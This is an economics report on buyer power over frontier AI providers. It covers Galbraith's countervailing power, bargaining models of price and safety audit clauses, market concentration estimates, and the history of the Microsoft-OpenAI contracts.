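# Buyer power over frontier AI model providers: cloud platforms, large companies and governments as customers

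## What countervailing power is and how a buyer gets better terms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems on sale at a given time. Only a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop and sell them, and these are usually called frontier model providers. Their customers range from individual subscribers to banks, software firms and defence ministries, and some are larger than OpenAI or Anthropic. Buyer power is a customer's ability to get better prices or terms than an ordinary customer. In AI it matters beyond price, because a customer that can push a provider on price might also push it on safety tests, outside audits or rules about use.

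Providers sell to customers directly or through cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing and resell models. Under a direct contract, the provider charges per seat for a chat product, or by the volume of text that the customer's software sends to the model and gets back. Small customers take the published terms, while large ones negotiate over price and other terms. A large customer may promise a minimum spend in return for a discount or reserved computing capacity. It may also ask the provider to delete its data after processing, give long notice before retiring a model, cover copyright claims, loosen or tighten the usage policy (the provider's rules on what customers may not do), or allow an audit.

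### Galbraith's claim

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term countervailing power in *American Capitalism* (1952) for the restraint that strong buyers place on strong sellers. *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints the book's central chapter in a version that also answers some of his critics. Economists since Adam Smith had looked to competitors to restrain a seller. A textile maker who overcharged, for example, lost customers to another textile maker. Galbraith thought this no longer described much of American industry. Where three or four firms dominate, newcomers find it hard to enter and the incumbents get used to not undercutting one another, so restraint has to come from customers or suppliers.

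Galbraith argued that private power "begets" the power that checks it. A seller's monopoly profits give the firms that deal with it both a reason to defend themselves and something to gain, a share of those profits. He saw the clearest case in labour. American unions were strongest where they faced strong corporations, as in steel, cars and rubber. Farm workers had hardly any unions, and he attributed this to farmers having neither power over their workers nor monopoly profits worth a union's effort. The exception was California, where large farms did have power over their workers, and farm workers there kept trying to organise.

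His retail examples carry over most easily to AI. The food chains, mail-order houses and department-store chains bought directly from manufacturers and could press them for better terms in several ways. A chain could set up its own source of supply, as Sears and the food chains did. It could give one supplier all its business in exchange for a lower price, which spared the supplier the cost of selling and advertising. Most often, it kept the supplier uncertain about the next order, which even the largest manufacturers had planned production around. Similarly, a cloud company can train its own AI models, a customer can commit its whole budget to one provider, and any customer can leave next year's renewal open.

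Galbraith thought countervailing power developed in some markets but not others. Car and oil companies avoided it by controlling distribution all the way to the motorist, much as a model provider avoids it by selling its own app to millions of subscribers. Small house builders never gained power over their suppliers and kept buying materials in small lots at high cost.

Galbraith thought the most serious limit on countervailing power was strong demand. When buyers are plentiful and supply is short, a seller need not give way to any particular customer, because others are waiting. He wrote that countervailing power then "does not function at all" as a restraint. This applies to AI, where providers have at times had more orders than computing capacity to fill them.

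Galbraith admitted in a 2001 headnote that he had carried the idea of countervailing power somewhat to the extreme. He offered cases that fit but no test that could have proved him wrong, and big retailers had other reasons to grow. The strong version of his claim, that concentration among sellers makes buyers large, also doesn't fit AI, because Amazon, Microsoft and the US government were enormous long before anyone sold a frontier model. Concentration among model sellers could still lead customers to organise, by buying jointly or paying to keep a second provider ready.

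### Sharing the profit instead of removing it

In *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954), the economist George Stigler objected that Galbraith had given no reason why a few large buyers facing a few large sellers would eliminate monopoly profit. The two sides might instead divide the profit differently, and the public would pay as much as before.

Alexander (2020) made this case more fully in *Countervailing Power*, written for the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that advocates strong competition law. She starts with bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer. If manufacturers band together to buy an input that only one firm makes, their joint bargaining may cancel the supplier's advantage, but they don't have to lower their own prices. The two sides will soon see that they both benefit from charging the final customer a monopoly price and splitting the proceeds,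 which they can do without an illegal agreement. She points to American health insurance, where some studies found that concentrated insurers paid hospitals less while patients' premiums still rose.

Galbraith argued that retail chains would pass their discounts on to consumers. Retailing is easy to enter, so a chain that kept its discounts would lose customers to one that passed them on. This argument depends on competition among the buyers, and Alexander accepts that discounts can reach consumers under that condition. She cites David Dranove and colleagues, who found that mergers between intermediaries lower consumer prices only where sellers are concentrated, the downstream market is highly competitive, and the merging firms are not close rivals. They doubted that many markets meet all three conditions.

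Kirkwood (2012), in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement*, is more hopeful. He distinguishes countervailing power from monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer over many small, weak suppliers such as farmers. A monopsonist gains by buying less to drive the price down, which tends to hurt everyone else. A buyer with countervailing power faces suppliers that have market power of their own, plays them against one another, and often ends up buying more at a lower price. Kirkwood reads the bilateral monopoly models as showing that consumers usually gain when the single buyer has no monopoly in its own market. He also lists ten situations in which a merger that adds to countervailing power does harm.

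Large customers of AI providers clearly belong to Kirkwood's second type. His dispute with Alexander is largely over how often the buyer faces real competition when it resells. How much competition a cloud platform faces when it resells models depends on how easily its own customers could leave, and the platform may well keep any discount it wins. A hospital or ministry that uses the model itself has no resale margin to protect.

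### Size, or the ability to switch

Antibiotic prices provide good evidence on whether big buyers get discounts at all. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) examines what American drugstores, hospitals and health-maintenance organisations paid for antibiotics between January 1992 and August 1996. The data cover 132 drugs and nearly the whole national market.

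Ellison and Snyder could separate the effect of a buyer's size from the effect of its ability to switch suppliers by comparing what chain drugstores (four or more stores) and independents (three or fewer) paid for the same drug, from the same manufacturer, in the same packaging and the same month. Chains are bigger, but both groups are equally able to switch. Neither can refuse to stock a patented drug that a doctor has prescribed, so both in effect face a monopolist. Once several firms make a generic copy, both can choose freely among them.

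A hospital can keep a formulary, a list of the drugs its doctors may prescribe, and leave a manufacturer off it, but a drugstore mostly has to fill the prescriptions its customers bring in.

| Type of drug | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Brand-name, no generic on sale | 0.2% more (indistinguishable from zero) | 8% less |
| Brand-name, generics on sale | 0.3% less | 33% less |
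| Generic, one maker | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Generic, several makers | 0.3% less (indistinguishable from zero) | 15% less |

Ellison and Snyder report these percentages as differences in logarithms, so the 33% is a discount of about 28%. Size alone got buyers no discount from a monopolist and at most about 2% elsewhere. Buyers that could refuse a drug and send doctors to another got much larger discounts.

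Hospitals might get discounts simply because they are bigger customers, which the study could not measure with its data. But their discounts were almost as large when the study compared them only with chain drugstores, even though the largest chain had over 6,200 stores and the largest hospital group had about 170 hospitals. Hospitals may also have received secret rebates that the data miss, which would make their true discount even larger. Chains got no discount on generics with several makers, where competition was fiercest, probably because competition had already pushed the price close to cost for everyone. Size therefore seems to bring a small discount only when sellers face some competition, but not fierce competition.

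Ellison and Snyder cite a British grocery inquiry that found a similar pattern. Big retailers got discounts on store-brand goods, where they could change supplier, but none on the suppliers' own brands. The finding therefore probably holds in other markets, but applying it to AI needs care. Language models are less interchangeable than copies of an antibiotic, because a company that has built its software and checks around one model has to spend money to switch. Ellison and Snyder's study also looked only at price, not at other contract terms.

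For a buyer of AI, being able to switch providers matters more than having a large budget. A company that has tested two models on its own work and can shift that work between them (called multi-homing) is much like a hospital that can choose which drugs to put on its formulary, its list of approved drugs. A company that spends ten times as much but depends on a single provider is closer to a drugstore that has to supply whatever drug the doctor prescribed.

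### A bargaining example

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard tool for bargaining problems in 1950. Each side has an outside option, meaning what it would do, and gain, if the deal failed. These options set the lowest price the seller would accept, L, and the highest price the buyer would accept, H. The Nash solution is the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (H − p)(p − L). This gives p = (H + L)/2, halfway between L and H.

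Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to a buyer and costs the provider $40 million a year to serve. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain equally, the price is $70 million a year and each side gains $30 million.

If the buyer has a rival model that would leave it 30 better off than buying nothing, it will pay no more than 70 for this one, because above that the rival is the better deal. The price falls to 55. If the provider then runs short of computing capacity, so that it could sell the same computing to someone else for 65, it will accept no less than 65 and the price rises to 67.5.

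| Situation | Provider's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Price agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternatives | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Buyer has a rival model | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Rival model, provider short of capacity | 65 | 70 | 67.5 |
| No rival model, provider short of capacity | 65 | 100 | 82.5 |

The third row is a numerical example of Galbraith's limit. The buyer still has all its alternatives, but it loses most of its discount because the provider now has alternatives too. If another customer offered the provider more than 70, this buyer and the provider would not make a deal.

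A buyer's skill and patience can be represented by β, the share of the joint gain it captures. The price is then H − β(H − L), where H is the most the buyer would pay and L is the least the seller would accept. A buyer that has no rival model but somehow captures three quarters of the gain pays 55, the same price an ordinary negotiator pays when it has a rival model available.

A buyer's size does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the price only by moving the two limits. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, collects the ways economists think it does this. A large customer may be cheaper to serve per unit. It can more believably threaten to make the product itself, which lowers the most it will pay. And if talks with it fail, the supplier has a lot of output to sell to other buyers, who will take it only at a lower price. In the example, this last effect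 might cut the provider's fallback from 65 to 50, and the price from 67.5 to 60.

But size can also tie the buyer down. A rival provider may not have the capacity to take over all of a giant customer's work. Suppose switching would now leave the buyer only 10 better off instead of 30. It would then pay up to 90, the price would be 70, and the large buyer would do worse than the smaller one did at 67.5. (These figures are for an equal slice of work in both cases.)

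The drop in price from 70 to 55 depends on the Nash formula's assumption that the buyer can fall back on the rival's offer while the two sides disagree. Under that assumption the offer lowers the price even though it is worth only 30 to the buyer, which the buyer already gained at a price of 70. In models where the parties take turns making offers and the buyer can only leave for good, a rival's offer has no effect unless it is worth more to the buyer than the deal it would otherwise get. The price would then stay at 70, and the rival's offer would have to be worth 45 to the buyer to bring it down to 55. The Nash formula is about right for a customer that already runs both models and can move work between them during a dispute. A customer that would need a year to migrate is in the second situation, where the rival's offer helps it less.

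### Why a strong buyer may not ask for an audit

Now suppose we add a frontier audit, an outside check of the provider's safety and security claims by auditors with access to non-public information. It costs the provider 10 in fees, staff time and disclosure. It is worth 4 to the buyer and 50 to outsiders, the people a dangerous failure or misuse of the model would hurt. In total, the audit costs 10 and brings benefits worth 54.

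If the contract with no alternatives includes the audit, the provider needs at least 50 and the buyer would pay up to 104, so the price is 77. The buyer pays 7 more for an audit worth 4 to it, and the provider collects 7 more but spends 10. Each gains 27 instead of 30, so neither wants the clause.

A stronger buyer does not change this. Suppose it can push the provider down to its lowest price. Without the audit it pays 40 and gains 60; with the audit it pays 50 and gains 54. Starting from a price of 70, a buyer that makes the provider pay for the audit gains 34, while one that uses the same pressure to get a price cut of 10 instead gains 40, at the same cost to the provider. As long as the audit costs more than it is worth to the two parties, the buyer does better to seek a lower price. The parties therefore include a clause if it raises their joint gain, and bargaining power only affects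 who bears its cost.

If a promise to delete data costs the provider 3 and is worth 12 to the buyer, they will agree on it even if the buyer is weak, and their relative bargaining power will affect only the price. If deletion also made it harder to catch someone misusing the model, that loss would fall on outsiders, so the buyer and provider would not take it into account.

Three such buyers can share one audit, which is worth 4 to each of them, or 12 in total, and costs 10. If they split the bill evenly, each pays about 3.33 and comes out 0.67 ahead. But each would do better still if the other two paid, because it would get the full 4 for nothing.

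With exactly three buyers, this temptation is weaker. The other two value the audit at 8 between them and would not pay 10, so a buyer that drops out loses the audit too. A written agreement that takes effect only if all three sign could therefore work. With a fourth buyer, any three can cover the cost, so each would rather let the others pay. Separate contracts are worse. A buyer negotiating alone leaves the audit out whatever it expects the others to do, because if they secure the audit it need not ask, and if they don't it must pay the whole 10 for a benefit of 4.

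The provider might pay for an audit itself. Once it has paid, the highest price each buyer will accept rises by 4 and each contract price rises by 2. Three customers bring in an extra 6, which does not cover the cost, but six bring in 12, which does. A provider with many customers who value an audit may therefore commission one even if none of them demands it. This depends on the customers noticing the audit and caring about it, and the outsiders' 50 still does not affect the provider's decision.

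Some buyers might take the benefit to outsiders into account. Alexander notes that final consumers almost never act as one bargaining unit, except when the federal government buys on their behalf. A public buyer that gave weight to even an eighth of the outsiders' benefit would value the audit at 10.25 and want it on its own account. A private buyer would also want the audit if law or an insurer made the buyer answerable for more than 6 of the harm that the audit prevents.

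### What the example assumes

This analysis assumes that each side knows the other's costs, values and alternatives, so they always reach a deal when one is worth making. Real negotiators have to guess at these. Suppose the provider thinks the model is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60 to the buyer, and can name only one final price. Asking 100 earns it 30 on average and asking 60 earns it 20, so it asks 100. Half the time, it loses a sale that would have given the two sides a gain of 20 to share. Buyers who want a joint audit have a similar problem, because each has a reason to claim that it values the audit at less than 4.

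A buyer that knows less about a model can also have more reason to demand an audit. If it believes there is a one-in-five chance of a hidden flaw that would cost it 80, an audit that would find the flaw in time is worth 16 to it. If the audit costs 10, even a single buyer has reason to insist on one. The buyers most likely to ask for outside checks are therefore those that would be harmed by a failure and cannot inspect the model themselves.

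The example also assumes that the price can move freely. If a list price or a budget rule fixes it at 70, a strong buyer cannot use its bargaining power to get a lower price, so it may use it to get contract terms it wants, such as the audit. This is perhaps the most likely way for bargaining power alone to produce safety terms that don't increase the parties' combined gain.

It also assumes that the parties set terms deal by deal. Providers often don't want to, and on price they have good reason, because, as Kirkwood describes, other buyers find out about a concession and demand the same. A provider that has to give every customer the cut from 70 to 55 loses 15 on each contract, so it will resist the first cut much harder. An audit is different because the provider pays for it once and can show the result to every customer at almost no further cost. A large buyer that can't get a lower price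 may have more success asking for a term that the provider can offer to everyone.

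## How concentrated the sellers and the buyers are

A customer's bargaining power depends partly on how many other sellers it could turn to and partly on how much of the seller's income it provides. Market shares are a rough guide to both. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In 2023, American merger guidelines lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

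### What companies spend on models

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers shared the other 12%. These widely quoted figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The three large shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144, if one firm had all of it. The market is therefore about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal sellers.

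These are shares of what companies pay for API access, which lets a customer's own software call a model. Menlo estimated this spending at $12.5 billion for 2025. Its $37 billion total also includes applications and infrastructure, and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) mistakenly applied the shares to that total. The shares also exclude chat products sold per seat, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, which Menlo counts as applications.

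Menlo estimated market shares by asking about 500 American decision-makers what portion of their AI work ran on each model. It weighted the answers by customer size and compared the result with published financial figures, but it did not see customers' bills. Anthropic's accounts, which became public later, suggest that Menlo's estimate for the company was too high. Menlo's figures of a 40% share and a $12.5 billion market would give Anthropic $5 billion, but its entire 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion. About $3.8 billion of that came from customers who pay by usage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That would be 30% of Menlo's market.

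Most of the gap closes if the 40% describes the end of the year rather than the whole year. Menlo put Anthropic's share at 24% a year earlier and at 32% in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). An average of about 30% for the year is consistent with that rise.

Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a reason to doubt the ranking, but it matters less for the concentration index, which barely depends on which firm comes first. If ten percentage points of Anthropic's share really belong to OpenAI, the index is 2,710. If they belong to firms too small to affect the index noticeably, it is 2,070, still above the threshold.

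The ranking has changed quickly. In 2023 Menlo estimated OpenAI's share at 50%, Anthropic's at 12% and Google's at 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. Over the next two years OpenAI lost almost half its share, while the index ended up about where it began. The market was growing so fast that new customers and new projects could have produced much of this change without many companies moving work they had already built, so it doesn't prove that customers switch easily.

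### Usage and head counts

Other measures make the sellers look much less concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, took usage shares from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of usage and every other provider had less than 16%. The index was 1,149, about what it would be with nine equal firms.

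Price explains part of the difference. Suppose one provider handles 20% of the text at $10 a unit and its rivals handle 80% at $1. The expensive provider earns 71% of the revenue. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, and they are much cheaper than the leading American models.

The other part is who uses OpenRouter. Developers go there because they want to move between models, while a bank with a negotiated contract buys directly or through its cloud platform. Akimitsu warns that the figures are a snapshot of one platform, not a census. Langfuse (2025), which sells a tool for logging what AI applications do, reported that OpenAI had 55.3% of the activity on Langfuse's service in September 2025, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%. That gives an index of at least 3,283, higher than Menlo's. So usage doesn't always look less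 concentrated than spending, and the result depends heavily on whose usage is measured.

Counting developers gives the lowest concentration figures. Akimitsu reports an index of around 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. "Frontier" is defined broadly here, covering 164 models released that year, and each model counts equally regardless of its revenue.

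The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Yet the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few firms dominate it. Only 8 developers offered the best quality available at some price level, and they usually kept that position for only a few months. The OECD also says market share data is hard to obtain.

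| What the shares measure | Date | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' API spending (Tully and colleagues) | End of 2025 | 40%, 27%, 21% | At least 2,770 |
| Activity on one logging tool (Langfuse) | September 2025 | 55%, 13%, 7% | At least 3,283 |
| Usage on one routing service (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 19%, others below 16% | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | – | About 490 |

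To assess buyer power, the market should include only the sellers a given customer would actually use. A start-up willing to use Chinese open-weight models has a dozen or more. Brookings notes that start-ups and independent developers welcome these models, while large companies' own developers use them little. Ruling them out excludes two thirds of the usage on OpenRouter. If three American companies split the remaining third equally, the index for a customer that did so would be 3,333. The spending figures therefore probably better reflect the position of a bank or a ministry, and the OpenRouter figures that of a small software firm.

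A small number of sellers can still compete hard. The OECD estimates that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Large customers' bills may rise anyway, because AI agents process far more text per task.

Menlo's market share estimates are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), more than two and a half times Menlo's estimate for the whole API market in 2025. Calculating a market share from that revenue would require comparable figures from OpenAI and Google.

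### Clouds and other large customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the obvious giants among the buyers. Their cloud platforms had 63% of the cloud infrastructure market in 2025, and that market's concentration index was 1,410, according to the Synergy Research Group figures that Akimitsu uses. The OECD quotes 74% for 2023, but from another source, so the two percentages don't establish a decline. Both measure the platforms' share as sellers of computing. Measuring how concentrated the buyers of models are would require each customer's share of a provider's sales.

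Anthropic disclosed some information about how concentrated its sales are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a public share offering, which appeared on 26 October 2026. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that sales through the three companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

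The same prospectus shows that no single customer provided more than 10% of revenue between January and September, and that the five largest together provided about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). But if three companies account for 48% of revenue, at least one of them must account for at least 16%. Anthropic must therefore be counting the company that uses Claude as the customer, not the cloud platform that bills it.

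Measured buyer concentration depends heavily on whether the three clouds count as buyers. Among the companies that use the models, no single customer is dominant, and the shares above put the index at no more than about 600. If the clouds count as buyers, they alone add at least 768, and possibly much more if one of them handles most of the sales.

The user usually decides which model to buy and how much, while the cloud company decides how prominently to offer it and can see its prices, so counting only one of them as the buyer is not quite right. Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they could favour their own models.

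Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) noted that two customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the top five together provided 21%, according to the research firm Sacra. But the amounts have grown. If the five provided a quarter of nine months' revenue, they paid $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each.

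The prospectus doesn't name them. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, repeats an unconfirmed guess by investors that the two 12% customers of 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both also offer their users models from OpenAI and Google. If the guess is right, these customers could send their users to a rival, like the buyers that got discounts in the antibiotic study.

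Coding is probably where large sellers and large buyers face each other most directly. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the market for coding models at the end of 2025 and OpenAI 21%, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,357. According to figures from the data firm CB Insights, cited by Brookings, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code have roughly equal shares and together hold over 70% of the market for coding tools. Those three shares contribute about 1,600 to that market's index. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and now competes with its own customers, because, like Galbraith's car makers, it has its own route to the end user.

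The concessions a 5% customer can win also depend on how fast the seller is growing, which is Galbraith's point about strong demand. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than seven times what an average top-five customer paid in the third quarter. At that rate, growth would have made up for the loss of one such customer within about two weeks.

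Buyers could quickly gain power if growth slowed. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. It can cancel some of those contracts, but must pay for the rest whether or not it uses the capacity. A provider paying for unused capacity has poor alternatives to a deal, so a customer worth billions of dollars would then have far more power than a 5% share would normally give it.

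These figures all cover one company. OpenAI earns more from individual subscribers and Google owns one of the clouds, so each may depend on large accounts quite differently.

### Which came first

The cloud market was already concentrated when sales of AI models were still small, so concentration among model sellers did not cause it. In 2023, the three largest cloud companies had 74% of their market by the OECD's figure, while Anthropic's revenue was $41 million and companies' total spending on generative AI was $1.7 billion by Menlo's. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the competition lawyers Stucke and Ezrachi trace the power of the large technology companies to economies of scale, data and network effects, and ask whether AI will disrupt that power or entrench it.

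The cloud companies may also have affected how concentrated the model sellers are. Training a frontier model takes more computing than most companies can pay for. Microsoft provided computing and money to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same for Anthropic. This plausibly helped keep the field small, since developers without such a backer had a harder time. But without Amazon and Google, Anthropic might never have become large enough to take customers from OpenAI, and the market could have been more concentrated than it is.

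High fixed costs and economies of scale explain more of the concentration in cloud computing and model development than either market's influence on the other. The OECD lists these features in both markets, and each would probably have ended up with a few large firms without the other's influence.

Anthropic's sales through the clouds rose from 11% to 48% of revenue after the model sellers had become few, which fits the timing of countervailing power but not the motive. Customers buy Claude through accounts they already have with a cloud company, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that the clouds' sales networks let it reach customers faster than it could alone. Nobody was combining to resist a strong seller, even if the clouds gained bargaining power from the arrangement.

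Cursor also grew large after the model sellers did, and for its own reasons. According to Menlo, it won individual developers with better features and a choice of models, and reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. The choice of models may be the closest thing here to Galbraith's mechanism, because a tool that offers several models protects its users against any one provider. But developers chose Cursor individually, and it was not created as a defence against Anthropic or OpenAI.

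Galbraith would have clearer support if buyers had merged, or formed a purchasing group, because there were so few model providers. The OECD's brief and Brookings' article both discuss how the market's structure affects customers, but neither mentions such a case. If a provider cuts off a customer, Brookings expects the customer to switch to another leading model or, failing that, to an open-weight one. Governments sometimes buy jointly, but most of the agencies they use for this are decades older than the market for models.

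## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI are the longest-running case of a large company bargaining with a frontier model provider. Microsoft invests in OpenAI, rents computing power to it, resells its models through Azure and builds them into Office and other products. The two companies have rewritten their main agreement repeatedly since 2019. Microsoft began with exclusive rights that OpenAI could end, and by 2026 it had traded most of them for weaker rights with fixed end dates. Outsiders know the terms mostly from the companies' summaries, Microsoft's filings and press reports that quote unnamed people.

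### Money and computing for exclusive rights

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory that had started as a non-profit and had just set up a for-profit arm to raise money. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, an Argentine news report, Microsoft became the only supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI agreed to run its systems only on Azure. OpenAI therefore had to spend its computing budget with its investor. The for-profit arm capped investors' earnings, and any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit.

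OpenAI probably accepted exclusivity because it had few alternatives. Training large models already took more computing than a small laboratory could pay for, and only a handful of companies could supply that much.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the companies announced a much larger Microsoft investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. Azure remained OpenAI's only cloud. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and its Copilot assistants, and resold them to Azure customers. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling access to OpenAI's technology on Microsoft's servers, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times article. Ámbito notes that neither company has publicly confirmed the percentage.

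Microsoft promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI. By the end of 2025 it had paid $11.7 billion, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises one of Microsoft's quarterly reports. News reports usually give the $13 billion as the amount already invested.

OpenAI's need for computing capacity soon outgrew what Microsoft could supply. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity and took a right of first refusal, which let it match rivals' offers before OpenAI accepted them.

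### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's rights covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built such a system, Microsoft would have no claim on it.

OpenAI presented this limit as protection for its mission. The non-profit's board was supposed to direct AGI towards the benefit of humanity, which would be hard if an investor already held a licence to sell it. But OpenAI could also use the clause as a threat in negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Windows Central repeated claims that OpenAI was considering declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human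 programmer.

Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract contained two separate tests. Under the first, OpenAI's board could declare on its own that the company had reached AGI, which would cut Microsoft off from later technology. The second, added in 2023, required OpenAI's systems to be capable of earning a set profit, and Microsoft had to agree that they met it. The Information, a technology news site, had earlier put that profit at about $100 billion. If both reports are right, Microsoft had a veto over the profit test but not over the board's declaration, which would explain why it was still worried.

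OpenAI could benefit from the clause without ever using it. Suppose access to OpenAI's future models is worth 100 to Microsoft, but Microsoft sees a one-in-five chance that OpenAI will end that access. The expected value of the access falls to 80, so Microsoft would give up as much as 20 to have the clause removed. As OpenAI's models improved, a declaration looked more plausible and Microsoft would concede more.

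### October 2025: a panel of experts and a fixed term

Microsoft also had a strong position in 2025, because OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and needed Microsoft's agreement. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change would remove the limit on investors' returns. SoftBank had made part of its promised investment depend on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of the year, so delay hurt OpenAI more than it hurt Microsoft.

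After almost a year of difficult talks, the companies announced a deal on 28 October. Under the terms set out by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft supported the restructuring and received about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth around $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

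OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI's board would no longer decide alone, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (2025) pointed out. The companies did not say in their announcement who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

The deal also changed what a declaration would do, which made the panel less important than it seemed. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods. But until the end of 2032, Microsoft would keep the models and products it was selling, so OpenAI could no longer threaten to leave it without a model to sell.

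OpenAI gained the right to develop products with other companies and offer some of them on any cloud, but products sold through an API had to stay on Azure. US national security agencies were an exception and could buy API access through any cloud.

### April 2026: certainty instead of exclusivity

That arrangement lasted six months. Under the amended agreement of 27 April 2026, described by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they must launch on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

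The Irish Times reports that Microsoft will keep receiving 20% of OpenAI's sales, including sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. These payments are capped, but neither company has published the amount. One of the newspaper's sources thought the cap was probably annual, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's phrase "total cap". The newspaper also wrote that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the companies' own wording, "through 2032", is more reliable.

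The exception to Azure's head start is also unclear. It applies if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support a product's needs. Read literally, this requires both conditions, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took it to mean that either is enough.

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times why the company had agreed: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The certainty was mainly about money, since the October deal had already protected Microsoft's access to the models. OpenAI's payments, which would have stopped if a panel had verified AGI in 2027, now continue to 2030.

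OpenAI wanted to sell through the cloud platforms its customers already used, and to show investors higher sales before a public share offering. In February it had also agreed to distribute its platform for AI agents through Amazon. Microsoft had considered suing for breach of contract but did not, and the April terms greatly reduced the legal risk of the Amazon deal.

OpenAI got one more concession. It told the Financial Times that it would gradually stop sharing frontier research with Microsoft, except what Microsoft needs to sell the products. Microsoft can keep selling OpenAI's models but will learn less about how to build its own.

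Exclusivity had become cheap for Microsoft to give up. Suppose a customer pays 100 to use an OpenAI model and serving that customer costs 50, an invented figure. At the reported 20% revenue share, Microsoft would have earned 30 on an Azure sale before April, after paying OpenAI 20. If OpenAI made the same sale through Amazon, Microsoft would receive 20 and have no serving costs, so losing the customer would cost it only 10.

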